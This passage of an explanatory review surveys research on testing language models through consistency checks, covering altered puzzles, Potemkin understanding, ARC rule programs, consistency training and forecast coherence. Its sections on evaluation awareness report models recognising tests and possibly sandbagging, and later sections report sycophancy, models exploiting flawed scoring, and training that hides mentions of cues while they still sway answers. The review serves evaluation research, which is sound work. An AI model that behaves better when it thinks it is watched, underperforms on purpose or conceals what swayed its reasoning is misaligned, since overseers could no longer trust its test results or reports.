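| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The products sum to 1/2, so the contestant already has the golden sheep with probability (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 and should not switch. Several models gave the memorized answer, "switch".

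In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made this kind of alteration on a larger scale. They took 25 classic puzzles and wrote 149 variants with different answers, many of them trivial. Six commercial models were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variants, their accuracy ranged from 29.5% for GPT-4o to 59.7% for o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

In one puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. The chance that at least two collide is 3/4, because they avoid each other only if all three go the same way, which happens in 2 of 8 cases. In a variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide. GPT, Gemini and Claude models still answered 3/4.

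One of those answers explicitly treated the phrase as meaning "randomly pick a direction". The phrase is odd enough that a person might also take it for a mistake, so some of the failures may reflect a guess about what the questioner meant rather than an inability to solve the puzzle as written. Consistent with this, a prompt that forbade memorized solutions and unstated assumptions, and told the models to reread the question, raised the accuracy of five open-weight models by 5 to 10 points.

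Avena and colleagues report that current commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic psychological tests. But a model can pass those tests because it has learned them. For example, it may have learned that the longer description must get the lower probability, and answer 10% for "bank teller" and 9% for "feminist bank teller". Those answers pass the And check even if the model has learned nothing about how common either group is.

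### When a human test is valid for a model

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation of why a few correct answers can mislead. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

An interpretation f of a concept, such as the haiku, is a rule that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). Someone understands the concept if their interpretation matches the correct one, f*. Nobody can check whether a student's f matches f* on every possible poem, so an exam has to rely on a small sample.

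The first premise is that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. A student who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku. The second premise is that a good exam takes advantage of this. Its questions form a keystone set, a minimal set S such that any human interpretation that agrees with the correct interpretation f* on S agrees with it everywhere. A person who answers every question in S correctly therefore understands the concept.

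Drawing the same conclusion about a model requires a further premise about how models can misunderstand. A model with an interpretation that no human would have may answer every question in S correctly and still misapply the concept elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the exam is valid for models if their possible interpretations are the same as humans'. This condition is sufficient but stronger than necessary, because it is enough that every wrong interpretation available to a model differs from f* on at least one question in S.

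To look for such cases, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still misclassified about 28% of examples, and failed on about 40% of tasks that required it to write an example or edit one. (The paper gives the classification figure as 0.55, because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1.)

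A blog post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the study has no human comparison group and that students also memorize definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't prove understanding even in humans. Both objections are strong, and they weaken the claim that models make mistakes humans don't. They don't weaken the finding that a correct definition is poor evidence that a model can use the concept, since it could have copied the definition from a textbook.

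The study also includes two tests of whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. In the first, a model wrote either an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged its own text in a separate session. In the second, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote related questions, answered them either correctly or with a deliberate mistake, and then graded the answers. The table shows how often each model's judgment differed from what its earlier task implied. The paper doubles these rates, so the table halves the paper's figures.

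| Model | Judging its own examples | Grading its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |

o3-mini was the most consistent model on the first test but disagreed with itself on a third of the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did badly on the first but better than most on the second. The tests used different subjects and tasks, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but a tester who used only one of them would have ranked the models very differently.

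### Contradicting a rule the model wrote

When a definition is in ordinary language, people can disagree about whether a model has applied it. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, avoided this problem by having models write rules as computer programs. They used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a hidden rule for turning one grid into another, and the usual task is to apply the rule to a new grid.

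Beger and colleagues added five tasks for each puzzle and ran each task in a new session. The model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five pairs of grids followed it, create a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and find an input that would produce a given output. They tested two open-weight models (Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) and three commercial ones (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), mostly with low reasoning effort.

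On 400 public puzzles, the models solved the usual task 63% to 89% of the time but completed all five other tasks on only 21% to 58% of puzzles. On 50 new puzzles made for the study, they solved the usual task 17% to 64% of the time and completed all five others on 1% to 8% of puzzles. Some of the models had probably seen the public puzzles in training, although the new puzzles may also have been harder.

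The researchers used the programs to check whether a model followed its own rule. They took the programs that worked on all of a puzzle's original examples and compared their output with the model's answers on three of the other tasks. On the public puzzles, the model's answer matched the program's output 99.1% of the time when the answer was right, but only 21.1% of the time when it was wrong.

The second figure is less surprising than it looks, because a wrong answer about a grid must contradict any program that is correct for that grid. A wrong answer can agree with the program only where the program is also wrong, which is possible because the researchers required it to work only on the original examples. The overall rate of contradiction is more informative. The researchers' counts imply that the models contradicted their own programs in about 8% of 20,626 comparisons on the public puzzles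 and about 24% of 891 on the new ones.

These contradictions have several possible causes. A person who writes a correct program can still slip when working through it by hand, and a model may infer a different rule from the same examples in another session. Random variation also matters. On 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks, repeating a typical task five times exposed at least one failure in 20.2% of trials, while giving the model each of the five tasks once did so in 25.5%. Repetition alone therefore exposed failures about four-fifths as often as varying the task.

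### How well models can identify a test

A model that recognizes none of the puzzles may still recognize that it is taking a test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. They worry that models will behave better in tests than in ordinary use, or will deliberately perform worse on them to hide what they can do.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

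Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's earlier models. The scores measure how well models can identify a test when asked, but not how often they consider the possibility unprompted.

Some models mention being tested without being asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite observations by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned evaluations in up to a third of its runs on some tests. They also cite Anthropic's report that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. The same study found that six open-weight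 models all distinguished tests from real use in their internal activations, so a model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognized it.

A model that seems to know it is being tested may only be recognizing the prompt's format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 smaller open-weight models, 24 of which identified tests better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714. They then used 5,733 prompts in which both test prompts and real ones appeared in benchmark and casual formats. The best score fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing. Gemma recognized more than 90% of the test prompts in benchmark format, but it also labelled almost all the real prompts in that format as tests.

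### Whether recognizing a test changes behaviour

Nayan and colleagues also gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt announced that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. Since compliance fell in both cases, the models may have become more cautious after any introduction that made the request sound serious, rather than behaving better because they knew about the test.

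Calling a situation hypothetical had a different effect on some models. It raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30 points. In a separate experiment with 2,587 pairs of prompts, it reduced outright refusals by a small DeepSeek model from 16.5% to 10.7%, mostly because more of its answers were ambiguous. Only one of the 15 correlations between the study's measures was significant. Models that were better at spotting tests tended to be less resistant to this kind of framing (a correlation of −0.79). Because the other measures were only weakly related, Nayan and colleagues conclude that no single awareness score reliably predicts how safely a model will behave in deployment.

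Experiments on activations provide more direct evidence of cause and effect. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite several in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signal associated with being tested changed models' behaviour on safety tests. These experiments show that the signal can affect behaviour, but not how often it does so in an ordinary consistency check.

### Exam-like and casual versions of a question

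One proposed way to detect such changes is to write every question twice, once as a formal exam question and once as a casual user message with informal spelling and punctuation. The tester asks each version in a separate session and compares the results. A model that deliberately underperforms on tests should do worse on the formal version, even though it can answer the question correctly.

Comparing a model's answers to casual and test-like versions of a question is itself a consistency check, since both versions have the same true answer, and it needs several controls. One version may be clearer, so the tester has to measure the usual gap in results on a model that has no reason to treat the versions differently. The casual version may also still look like a test, especially if it offers multiple-choice options. The tester can check this by adding a statement that the question is part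 of an evaluation. If the results change, the model was probably not treating the original casual version as a test.

For forecasts, a tester could compare how often formal and casual questions produce consistency violations, instead of comparing accuracy. A formal negation pair might ask for "the probability that women hold more than half of US Senate seats in 2035" and then for the probability that they do not. The casual version might ask "think most senators will be women by 2035? rough % is fine" and, in another session, "what are the odds women still don't have a majority in the senate in 2035?" If the formal answers sum to 100% and the casual ones don't, the formal style is helping the model pass.

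If formal wording reduced a model's violations, the reason would still be unclear. It might lead the model to respond as if it were being tested, but it might also prompt more careful estimates. Equal numbers of violations under formal and casual wording would not rule out recognition either, because the two questions in each pair are obvious opposites in both versions. To test for recognition, the tester has to vary how obvious that relation is, as matched questions do, as well as the tone.

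A model may also suspect that it is being tested without knowing what the test checks. For example, it may be unable to tell which related questions the tester will ask in other sessions.

None of the studies of evaluation awareness described here measures whether a model's probabilities become more coherent when it recognizes a test. The closest evidence is the negation prompt that Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-4. But they used it to tell the model about the test, the relation being tested and how to satisfy it, so the drop in violations can't show whether knowing about the test would have been enough to cause it.

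## Training a model on the checks

A developer can use a consistency check to train a model as well as to test it. The check gives a group of answers a violation score, and training can adjust the model's parameters to lower that score. This doesn't require an answer key.

If a model assigns probability p to a statement and q to its negation, the guaranteed profit is |p + q − 1|/2. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of 0.05, and training with this profit as the penalty would push both answers down until they summed to 1. But the penalty is zero for every pair that sums to 1, so it doesn't favor the most accurate pair.

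Training also changes what a low score means. If a model has not been trained on negation pairs, a low score on them is some evidence that its estimates are stable and fit together. Training on those pairs rewards anything that lowers the score, including applying a rule triggered by the word "not" or giving uninformative answers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Correcting a model's forecasts without retraining it has a similar limit. Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable gains from ArbitrageForecaster on checks it did not enforce. To find out what a model learned from training on a check, testers have to use relations, wordings and facts that the training did not include.

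### The argument for training on consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for consistency despite such problems. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can't penalize a fault that shows only when two answers are compared. For example, a model may praise an essay when the user claims to have written it and criticize it when the user claims to dislike it, though each reply may look reasonable by itself. Pres and colleagues doubt that more data will solve this, because such faults persist even though developers already use nearly all the text they can easily get.

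Their objective uses the same kind of relations as the general form of a check, with R among the questions and S among the answers. The function φ is −1 if R holds but S fails, and 0 otherwise. Training then maximizes

L(θ) + λ E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, E for the average over the answers it might give, and λ for the weight on consistency. L measures how well the model does on individual questions, judged by known answers or another outside standard.

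Pres and colleagues keep L in the objective "to prevent trivial solutions". Without it, a model that answered 50% to everything would get the best possible score on negation pairs. They also describe a stricter version that allows only parameters satisfying the consistency condition, and another that pulls the model towards the nearest consistent set of answers. Developers usually approximate this last version by generating answers, discarding the inconsistent ones and training the model on the rest.

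Critics could object that someone still has to specify which questions are related and how. Pres and colleagues argue that judging whether two answers are consistent is easier than writing the right answers, and that language models can do much of the judging. Their argument is convincing for negation, but less so when the relation depends on facts about the world. A judge that wrongly treats two questions as equivalent would train the model to give the same answer to both.

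Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious to be useful. They suggest training for consistency alongside ordinary objectives, or adding it afterwards with a limit on how much the model may change. They leave open how often consistency training would make a model too rigid for tasks that need flexibility. They also discuss the worry that strong pressure for consistency could lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which might help it recognize when it is being trained or tested. They think a wide range of consistency conditions would make deception harder to sustain, but accept that consistent behaviour doesn't guarantee honesty.

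Their most ambitious suggestion is that consistency training might generalize, just as training a model on some instructions teaches it to follow others. They report no experiment that tests this.

### Training against guaranteed profit

Dragonevskiy tested how far such training generalizes by using guaranteed profit as a penalty. The first experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model in the earlier measurements. Four runs trained the model only on real-world facts with known answers. Four others used the same questions but added a penalty for inconsistency between a statement and its negation, and between answers to the same statement in the Russian and English formats.

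The table shows average results on material left out of training. The penalty did not cover conjunction or transitivity. In the chained questions, the model had to compare A and C using facts such as "A is higher than B" and "B is higher than C".

| Measure | Before training | Facts only | Facts and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on negation, median | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
| Profit between formats, mean | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 |
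| Profit on conjunction, mean | 0.070 | 0.118 | 0.069 |
| Profit on transitivity, mean | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 86.2% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy on chained questions | 72.0% | 95.0% | 70.4% |

A median profit of 0.003 means that the two probabilities in a typical negation pair summed to within 0.6 percentage points of 100%. A tester who looked only at the first row would conclude that the training had worked. But accuracy was lower than with training on facts alone, and the averages combine very different runs. One of the penalized runs reached 97.5% on chained questions with a negation profit of 0.006, while two others scored no better than chance on chained questions.

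Dragonevskiy found that training made the model collapse in two ways. It either answered 50% to every question or gave extreme answers that were consistent with each other but no longer related to the truth. Both kinds of forecaster can pass a check without knowing anything about its subject.

### Tying the answers to known facts

The next experiment added a penalty that Dragonevskiy calls an anchor. For statements in the bets that were known to be true or false, the penalty was 0.5(p − t)², where p is the model's answer and t is the target, 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The negation of each statement had the opposite target. The penalty was 0.125 for an answer of 50% and 0.5 for a certain but wrong answer. Statements about invented things had no anchor, because 50% is a reasonable answer to them.

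In theory, this term should not conflict with the penalty for inconsistency. Dragonevskiy extends a known theorem that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones lowers their total squared error, whatever the truth is. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find good answers, and the first experiment shows that it can settle on consistent but useless ones.

With ten runs in each group, the results were much better. To separate the effects of the anchor and the penalty, Dragonevskiy later added ten runs with the anchor but no penalty. The paper doesn't give the last three measures for those runs.

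| Measure | Before training | Facts only | Facts and anchor | Facts, anchor and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on negation, median | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Profit between formats, mean | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |
| Profit on transitivity, mean | 0.0036 | 0.020 | – | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | – | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chained questions | 73.0% | 94.0% | – | 91.4% |

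The anchor alone cut negation violations by more than half compared with training on facts only, which makes sense because targets of t and 1 − t already sum to 1. Only the penalty reduced inconsistency between formats. Accuracy stayed close to that of the facts-only models, although one of the ten runs clearly got worse and another narrowly missed Dragonevskiy's standard for chained questions.

The anchor may not be the only reason the runs avoided collapse, because Dragonevskiy also lowered the penalty's weight from 1 to 0.3 and changed how the final model was chosen. The lower weight was not essential, since four extra runs with the original weight also kept their accuracy. Under the new selection rule, the experiment scored the current version every 200 steps for accuracy and consistency on separate questions, and kept the best version. This rule could have selected a version from before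 a run collapsed, and every run with the anchor used it.

The evidence that consistency spread to other checks is weak. Transitivity violations fell in all ten runs, but they were already tiny before training. In the first experiment, conjunction violations were the same after training as before. Training on facts alone made the model less consistent on negation, conjunction and transitivity, even as it learned more correct answers. The penalty's clearest benefit was that it prevented this loss of consistency.

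### A trader that learns where to bet

In these experiments, Dragonevskiy's program had a list of which statements were related and could calculate the most profitable bet exactly. Ordinary text doesn't come with such a list, so a further experiment replaced the calculation with a small neural network that had to learn where to bet.

The network divided its stake among eight possible bets. Four were genuine, and four were decoys whose supposed relation was false, such as a statement paired with "it is not the case that" followed by an unrelated statement. No stake on a decoy could guarantee a profit. The network's inputs did not include which bets were genuine, only the model's probabilities and superficial features such as negation words, overlap in wording and whether the formats matched.

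Over four runs, the bettor learned to put about 75% of its stake on genuine bets, up from about 50% at the start. Training against the bettor reduced the model's median negation profit to 0.000 and its profit between formats to 0.041, about the same as training against the exact calculation. The model's accuracy on facts was 83.6%, but its accuracy on chained questions averaged only 73.5%, roughly the same as before any training.

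The experiment shows that a trader can find useful bets without a list of correct relations when the wording makes those relations obvious, but it didn't test the trader on less obvious ones. The decoys tested only the trader. They never produced a guaranteed profit, so they didn't penalize the model for treating unrelated statements as opposites.

Larger models were harder to train stably. Training Qwen2.5-7B with the settings from the 1.5-billion-parameter model reduced its median negation profit from 0.118 to 0.000, but one of four runs collapsed to 51.3% accuracy on facts. Dragonevskiy later tried a weaker penalty in two runs and a stronger anchor in two others. None of the four collapsed, which suggests the original settings caused the collapse, but two runs per setting is a very small test.

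### A negation wording the model had not trained on

Almost perfect scores on negation could mean that the model had learned only how to respond to one phrase. All the training questions expressed negation with the Russian for "it is not the case that". Dragonevskiy tested another template, "it is false that", on Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters from a different family. (The saved Qwen models from the main experiment no longer existed.)

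The control group trained only on facts. The last column shows how far the sum of the two probabilities in a typical pair was from 100%.

| Model and wording | Median profit | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with penalty, familiar wording | 0.0000076 | 0.0015 points |
| Trained with penalty, new wording | 0.0052 | 1 point |
| Control, new wording | 0.126 | 25 points |

On the new wording, the model's violations were about 24 times smaller than the control's, so most of what it learned carried over from the familiar phrase. The change in wording still had an effect. Violations rose several hundredfold from about 0.0000076, although the ratio is so large mainly because the starting value was almost zero. A gap of one percentage point would still pass most checks.

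The result therefore suggests that the learning was mostly general, with some dependence on wording. Dragonevskiy reads it the same way. The Qwen models trained with only the anchor showed no clear dependence on wording (a median of 0.118 on the familiar phrase and 0.128 on the new one), but they were much less consistent to begin with.

The medians make the trained Phi model look better than it was. Its mean profit on negation was lower than the control's (0.076 versus 0.221), but 0.076 is still an average gap of 15 points, so a minority of pairs must have had large violations.

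"It is false that" also signals negation as explicitly as the phrase it replaced. A model could handle both phrases by recognizing that one question denies the other, and still fail on a pair with no such phrase, such as "Mountain A is higher than mountain B" and "Mountain B is at least as high as mountain A". Testing one new template doesn't show how the model would do on such pairs. Dragonevskiy also trained only small models, and larger ones might generalize better or satisfy the penalty in subtler ways.

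### Training on outcomes alone

A developer can instead reward accurate forecasts and leave the consistency checks out of training. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* did this with Qwen3-8B, using about 52,000 questions that another model had written from news articles. A typical question might ask who will become a country's prime minister by a certain date. The model gave an answer and the probability q that it was right. The reward was

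2 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer, and

−q² for a wrong one.

When q was 0.6, a correct answer earned 1.84 and a wrong one lost 0.36. The training also used about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, for which the reward was based on the Brier score alone. Neither reward compared answers to different questions.

Rewarding outcomes can also produce degenerate answers. In an earlier version, the researchers rewarded correct answers with 1 − (1 − q)², leaving out the extra point for being correct. The model learned to answer "Unknown" with a probability near zero on about 40% of questions, with almost no penalty. Adding the extra point made even an unlikely guess worth attempting, and the share fell to about 4%.

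The researchers then tested the original and trained models on the ten checks from Paleka and colleagues, using questions about events up to 2028. The table shows the average arbitrage metric for each check, and the last column shows the change under the frequentist metric.

| Check | Before | After | Change | Frequentist change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% | +37% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% | −17% |
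| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% | −39% |
| AndOr | 0.033 | 0.025 | −25% | −9% |
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% | −42% |
| Or | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% | +28% |
| But | 0.040 | 0.027 | −31% | −14% |
| Cond | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% | −2% |
| CondCond | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% | +1% |
| ExpEvidence | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% | −19% |
| All ten | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% | −4% |

(The paper's main text gives overall improvements of 44% and 19%, which do not match these results from its appendix.)

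Violations fell on nine of the ten checks under the arbitrage metric. The improvement is modest, but it is more informative than an equal improvement from training on the checks, because this model's training did not reward it for learning their particular patterns. However, the result comes from only one model, and part of the difference could be due to a change in how extreme its answers were.

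The worse result on negation is odd, since negation is one of the simplest relations. Training might have shifted the model's probabilities in one direction. If it lowered every answer by five points, two paraphrases would still agree, but a negation pair that had summed to 100% would now sum to 90%. The paper does not test this explanation. Dragonevskiy saw a similar pattern in a smaller model, where training on facts alone improved accuracy but raised negation violations. Rewarding correct answers one at a time can therefore make a model more accurate without making its answers to opposite questions consistent.

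### Training a model to ignore hints

Developers have used consistency training most directly against biasing cues, pieces of text that point to an answer without giving evidence for it, such as "I believe the answer is B." A model passes the check if it gives the same answer to a question with and without the cue. Changing an answer to match a user's stated opinion is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear.

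Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), a method from Chua and colleagues, records the model's answer to a question without a biasing cue, then trains it to give the same answer when the cue is present. Activation consistency training (ACT), from Irpan, Turner and colleagues, instead trains the model to have the same activations with and without the cue. The two methods reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash about equally, but they can change a model in different ways, and you can't tell which kind of change occurred from the fact that the model passes the check. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, the activations that ACT tries to match moved further apart.

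Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared these methods with two others on the same data. One matches the model's attention patterns, which govern how it draws on different parts of a prompt. The other, rate matching, rewards the model for choosing the suggested option about as often with the cue as without it. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, always putting the suggested answer before the question.

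All four methods reduced how often a wrong suggestion changed a correct answer. On Gemma, BCT and rate matching removed at least three-quarters of this effect, and the other two removed about half. On Llama, rate matching removed nearly all of it. The methods were less effective against kinds of cue absent from the training, such as misleading worked examples.

Training Gemma on its own answers to prompts without cues achieved two-thirds of BCT's reduction in how often the model followed the trained cue. Some of BCT's benefit on Gemma therefore did not come from comparing prompts with and without cues. The same control made Llama follow cues more often.

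### Correct hints and hints in new places

Gupta and colleagues then tested correct suggestions. They took questions that the models answered wrongly without help and suggested either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often, and the drop was about as large for correct suggestions as for wrong ones.

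A model can fully satisfy the training objective by ignoring every cue. Whether that is a fault depends on how much the user's opinion should count. The model should ignore a random suggestion, but if the user is a doctor describing a patient, the opinion may be good evidence, and a model that gives the same answer regardless is passing a check that shouldn't apply.

Gupta and colleagues also tried two versions of BCT whose training targets depended on whether the suggestion was right. Under both, correct suggestions kept more of their influence, but so did wrong ones, so neither version taught the models to tell the two apart.

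The improvement also depended on where the suggestion appeared. When it came at the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the effect of wrong suggestions, and BCT made Llama slightly more likely to follow them than before training. The two prompts had the same logical relation as in training, but the agreement had largely disappeared, which is the observable sign of passing by recognition. The improvement from rate matching on Llama depended much less on position.

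To check whether late suggestions were simply more persuasive, Gupta and colleagues compared suggestions that the original model had followed about equally often before and after the answer options. On Llama, ACT still removed 82% of the effect of suggestions placed before the options, but only 17% of the effect of those placed after. Using suggestions in four positions during BCT made it work on suggestions at the end of the prompt too, but on Llama this halved its effect on those at the beginning.

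Tests of the models' internals suggest that training weakened the influence of cues without removing the mechanism behind it. Gupta and colleagues took a few attention heads, which carry information between parts of the prompt, and reset them to the values they had without a cue. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, while resetting randomly chosen heads corrected at most 12%. Both models are small and answered with only a letter, so the results may not hold for larger models that reason at length.

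### When only the mention of a hint disappears

A model that writes out its reasoning may mention that the user suggested answer B, which tells a reader that the suggestion may have affected the answer. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) teaches the model to reproduce a response to the same prompt without the suggestion, and that response never mentions it. The model may therefore learn to stop mentioning the suggestion while still following it.

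In the experiments that introduced rate matching, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B mentioned cues much less often after BCT, on questions where the cues still changed their answers. The drop also occurred with kinds of cue that were not in the training data. Rate matching rewards only how often the model chooses each answer and does not constrain its reasoning. It mostly preserved these mentions, and on new kinds of cue it reduced the bias at least as much as BCT.

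The same could happen with a model's remarks about being tested. Training it to respond identically to test-like and ordinary prompts might remove the remarks without making it less aware of tests.

### When training makes sycophancy worse

BCT and ACT train a model to behave with the cue as it does without it. If the model already behaves badly without the cue, training can reinforce that behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026) studied this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, using 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. They applied seven methods, including BCT, ACT and several that select or revise the model's own answers for further training.

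The results depended on the kind of misbehaviour. In models that exploited flaws in how a task was scored, ACT reduced the exploitation by 55.2 percentage points on average and BCT by 48.5. In sycophantic models, ACT increased sycophancy by 18.8 points and BCT by 10.0, although BCT's effect varied so much between runs that it could be due to chance. Across all the methods, only a quarter of 174 runs reduced sycophancy.

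Africa and Mani attribute the difference between these results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, which were usually not sycophantic without a cue. The sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers even without the cue, so training copied the behaviour from one prompt to the other. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points when it started from Llama models without instruction training, but the average change was close to zero for the instruction-trained versions.

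They also suggest that consistency training tends to remove behaviour that varies from prompt to prompt and strengthen behaviour that stays the same. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the attempts to exploit scoring took many forms. To measure this, they compared the training answers from a small and a large Llama model. The two models' answers differed about ten times as much for scoring exploits as for sycophancy. This result supports the explanation only indirectly, since it measures variation between models rather than between prompts.

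Training a model on its own output doesn't by itself explain the increase in sycophancy. In a control experiment, Africa and Mani trained each model on a single answer it had given to each prompt, without selecting or revising it. Sycophancy barely changed, though attempts to exploit scoring still fell by 7.1 points. Training on the answers in which the model was most confident raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and training on answers it had revised raised sycophancy by 7.8.

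Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for harmful behaviour again afterwards. A developer using BCT or ACT can also look for this problem before training by comparing a sample of the model's answers to prompts without cues against an answer key, since the training will teach the model to repeat those answers.

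## Whether consistent models are more accurate

If consistent models also tend to be accurate, a tester without an answer key can choose the better of two models by picking the one with fewer consistency violations. Several groups have tested for this link on questions with known answers, and their results appear to conflict.

### What coherence guarantees about accuracy

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd et al., 2007) proves that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set gets a better accuracy score whatever happens. This holds for the Brier score and every other continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score only when they state the probability they believe.

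Suppose a model answers 0.5 and 0.6 to a negation pair. The nearest coherent answers are 0.45 and 0.55. If the event happens, the total squared error falls from 0.61 to 0.605, and if it doesn't, from 0.41 to 0.405. The saving is 0.005 either way, which is the squared distance between the two sets of answers (0.05² + 0.05²). Dragonevskiy gives the general rule:

error after correction ≤ error before correction − squared distance moved.

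The theorem compares a forecast with a corrected version of itself, so it doesn't imply that coherent forecasters beat incoherent ones. Answers of 0.01 and 0.99 are coherent, but if the event happens their total squared error is 1.96, more than three times that of the incoherent answers 0.5 and 0.6. Predd and colleagues also proved that no coherent forecast beats a different coherent forecast in every possible outcome. Finding out whether coherent models are usually more accurate requires data.

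### Violations and Brier scores

Paleka and colleagues looked for this pattern in models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and o1-mini. They used 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 based on news articles. All the questions resolved in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended.

For each check, they calculated the correlation across forecasters between average violation and Brier score. Lower is better on both, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

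| Check | Arbitrage, platform | Arbitrage, news | Frequentist, platform | Frequentist, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
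| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

How well consistency predicts accuracy depends on the check. On the arbitrage metric, Cond had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with the Brier score, while negation had 0.60 on platform questions and −0.36 on news questions. Ranking forecasters by negation alone would have been worse than chance on the news questions.

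Some of the correlation may reflect general ability, since a better model could be both more consistent and more accurate without either causing the other. To gauge this, the researchers also correlated the Brier score with the error rate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. MMLU error predicted forecasting accuracy almost as well as the combined consistency score did. Its correlation with the Brier score was 0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions, compared with 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten consistency checks together on the arbitrage metric.

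The consistency score could still add something to MMLU. Suppose its correlation with MMLU error were 0.6. After allowing for MMLU, its correlation with the Brier score on platform questions would be

(0.62 − 0.6 × 0.55) / √[(1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.55²)] ≈ 0.43.

The same calculation for Cond gives about 0.88, so general ability of the kind MMLU measures would explain much less of that result.

A constant answer of 50% fails only three checks: Cond, CondCond and But. These checks also had the three highest correlations for news questions on the arbitrage metric, as one would expect if a useful check has to penalize uninformative answers. However, on the frequentist metric, the And check did slightly better than Cond and CondCond on news questions, and the But check had an arbitrage correlation of only 0.20 on platform questions. The data also don't rule out other explanations for the high correlations,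 such as that conditional questions are harder and so reveal larger differences between models.

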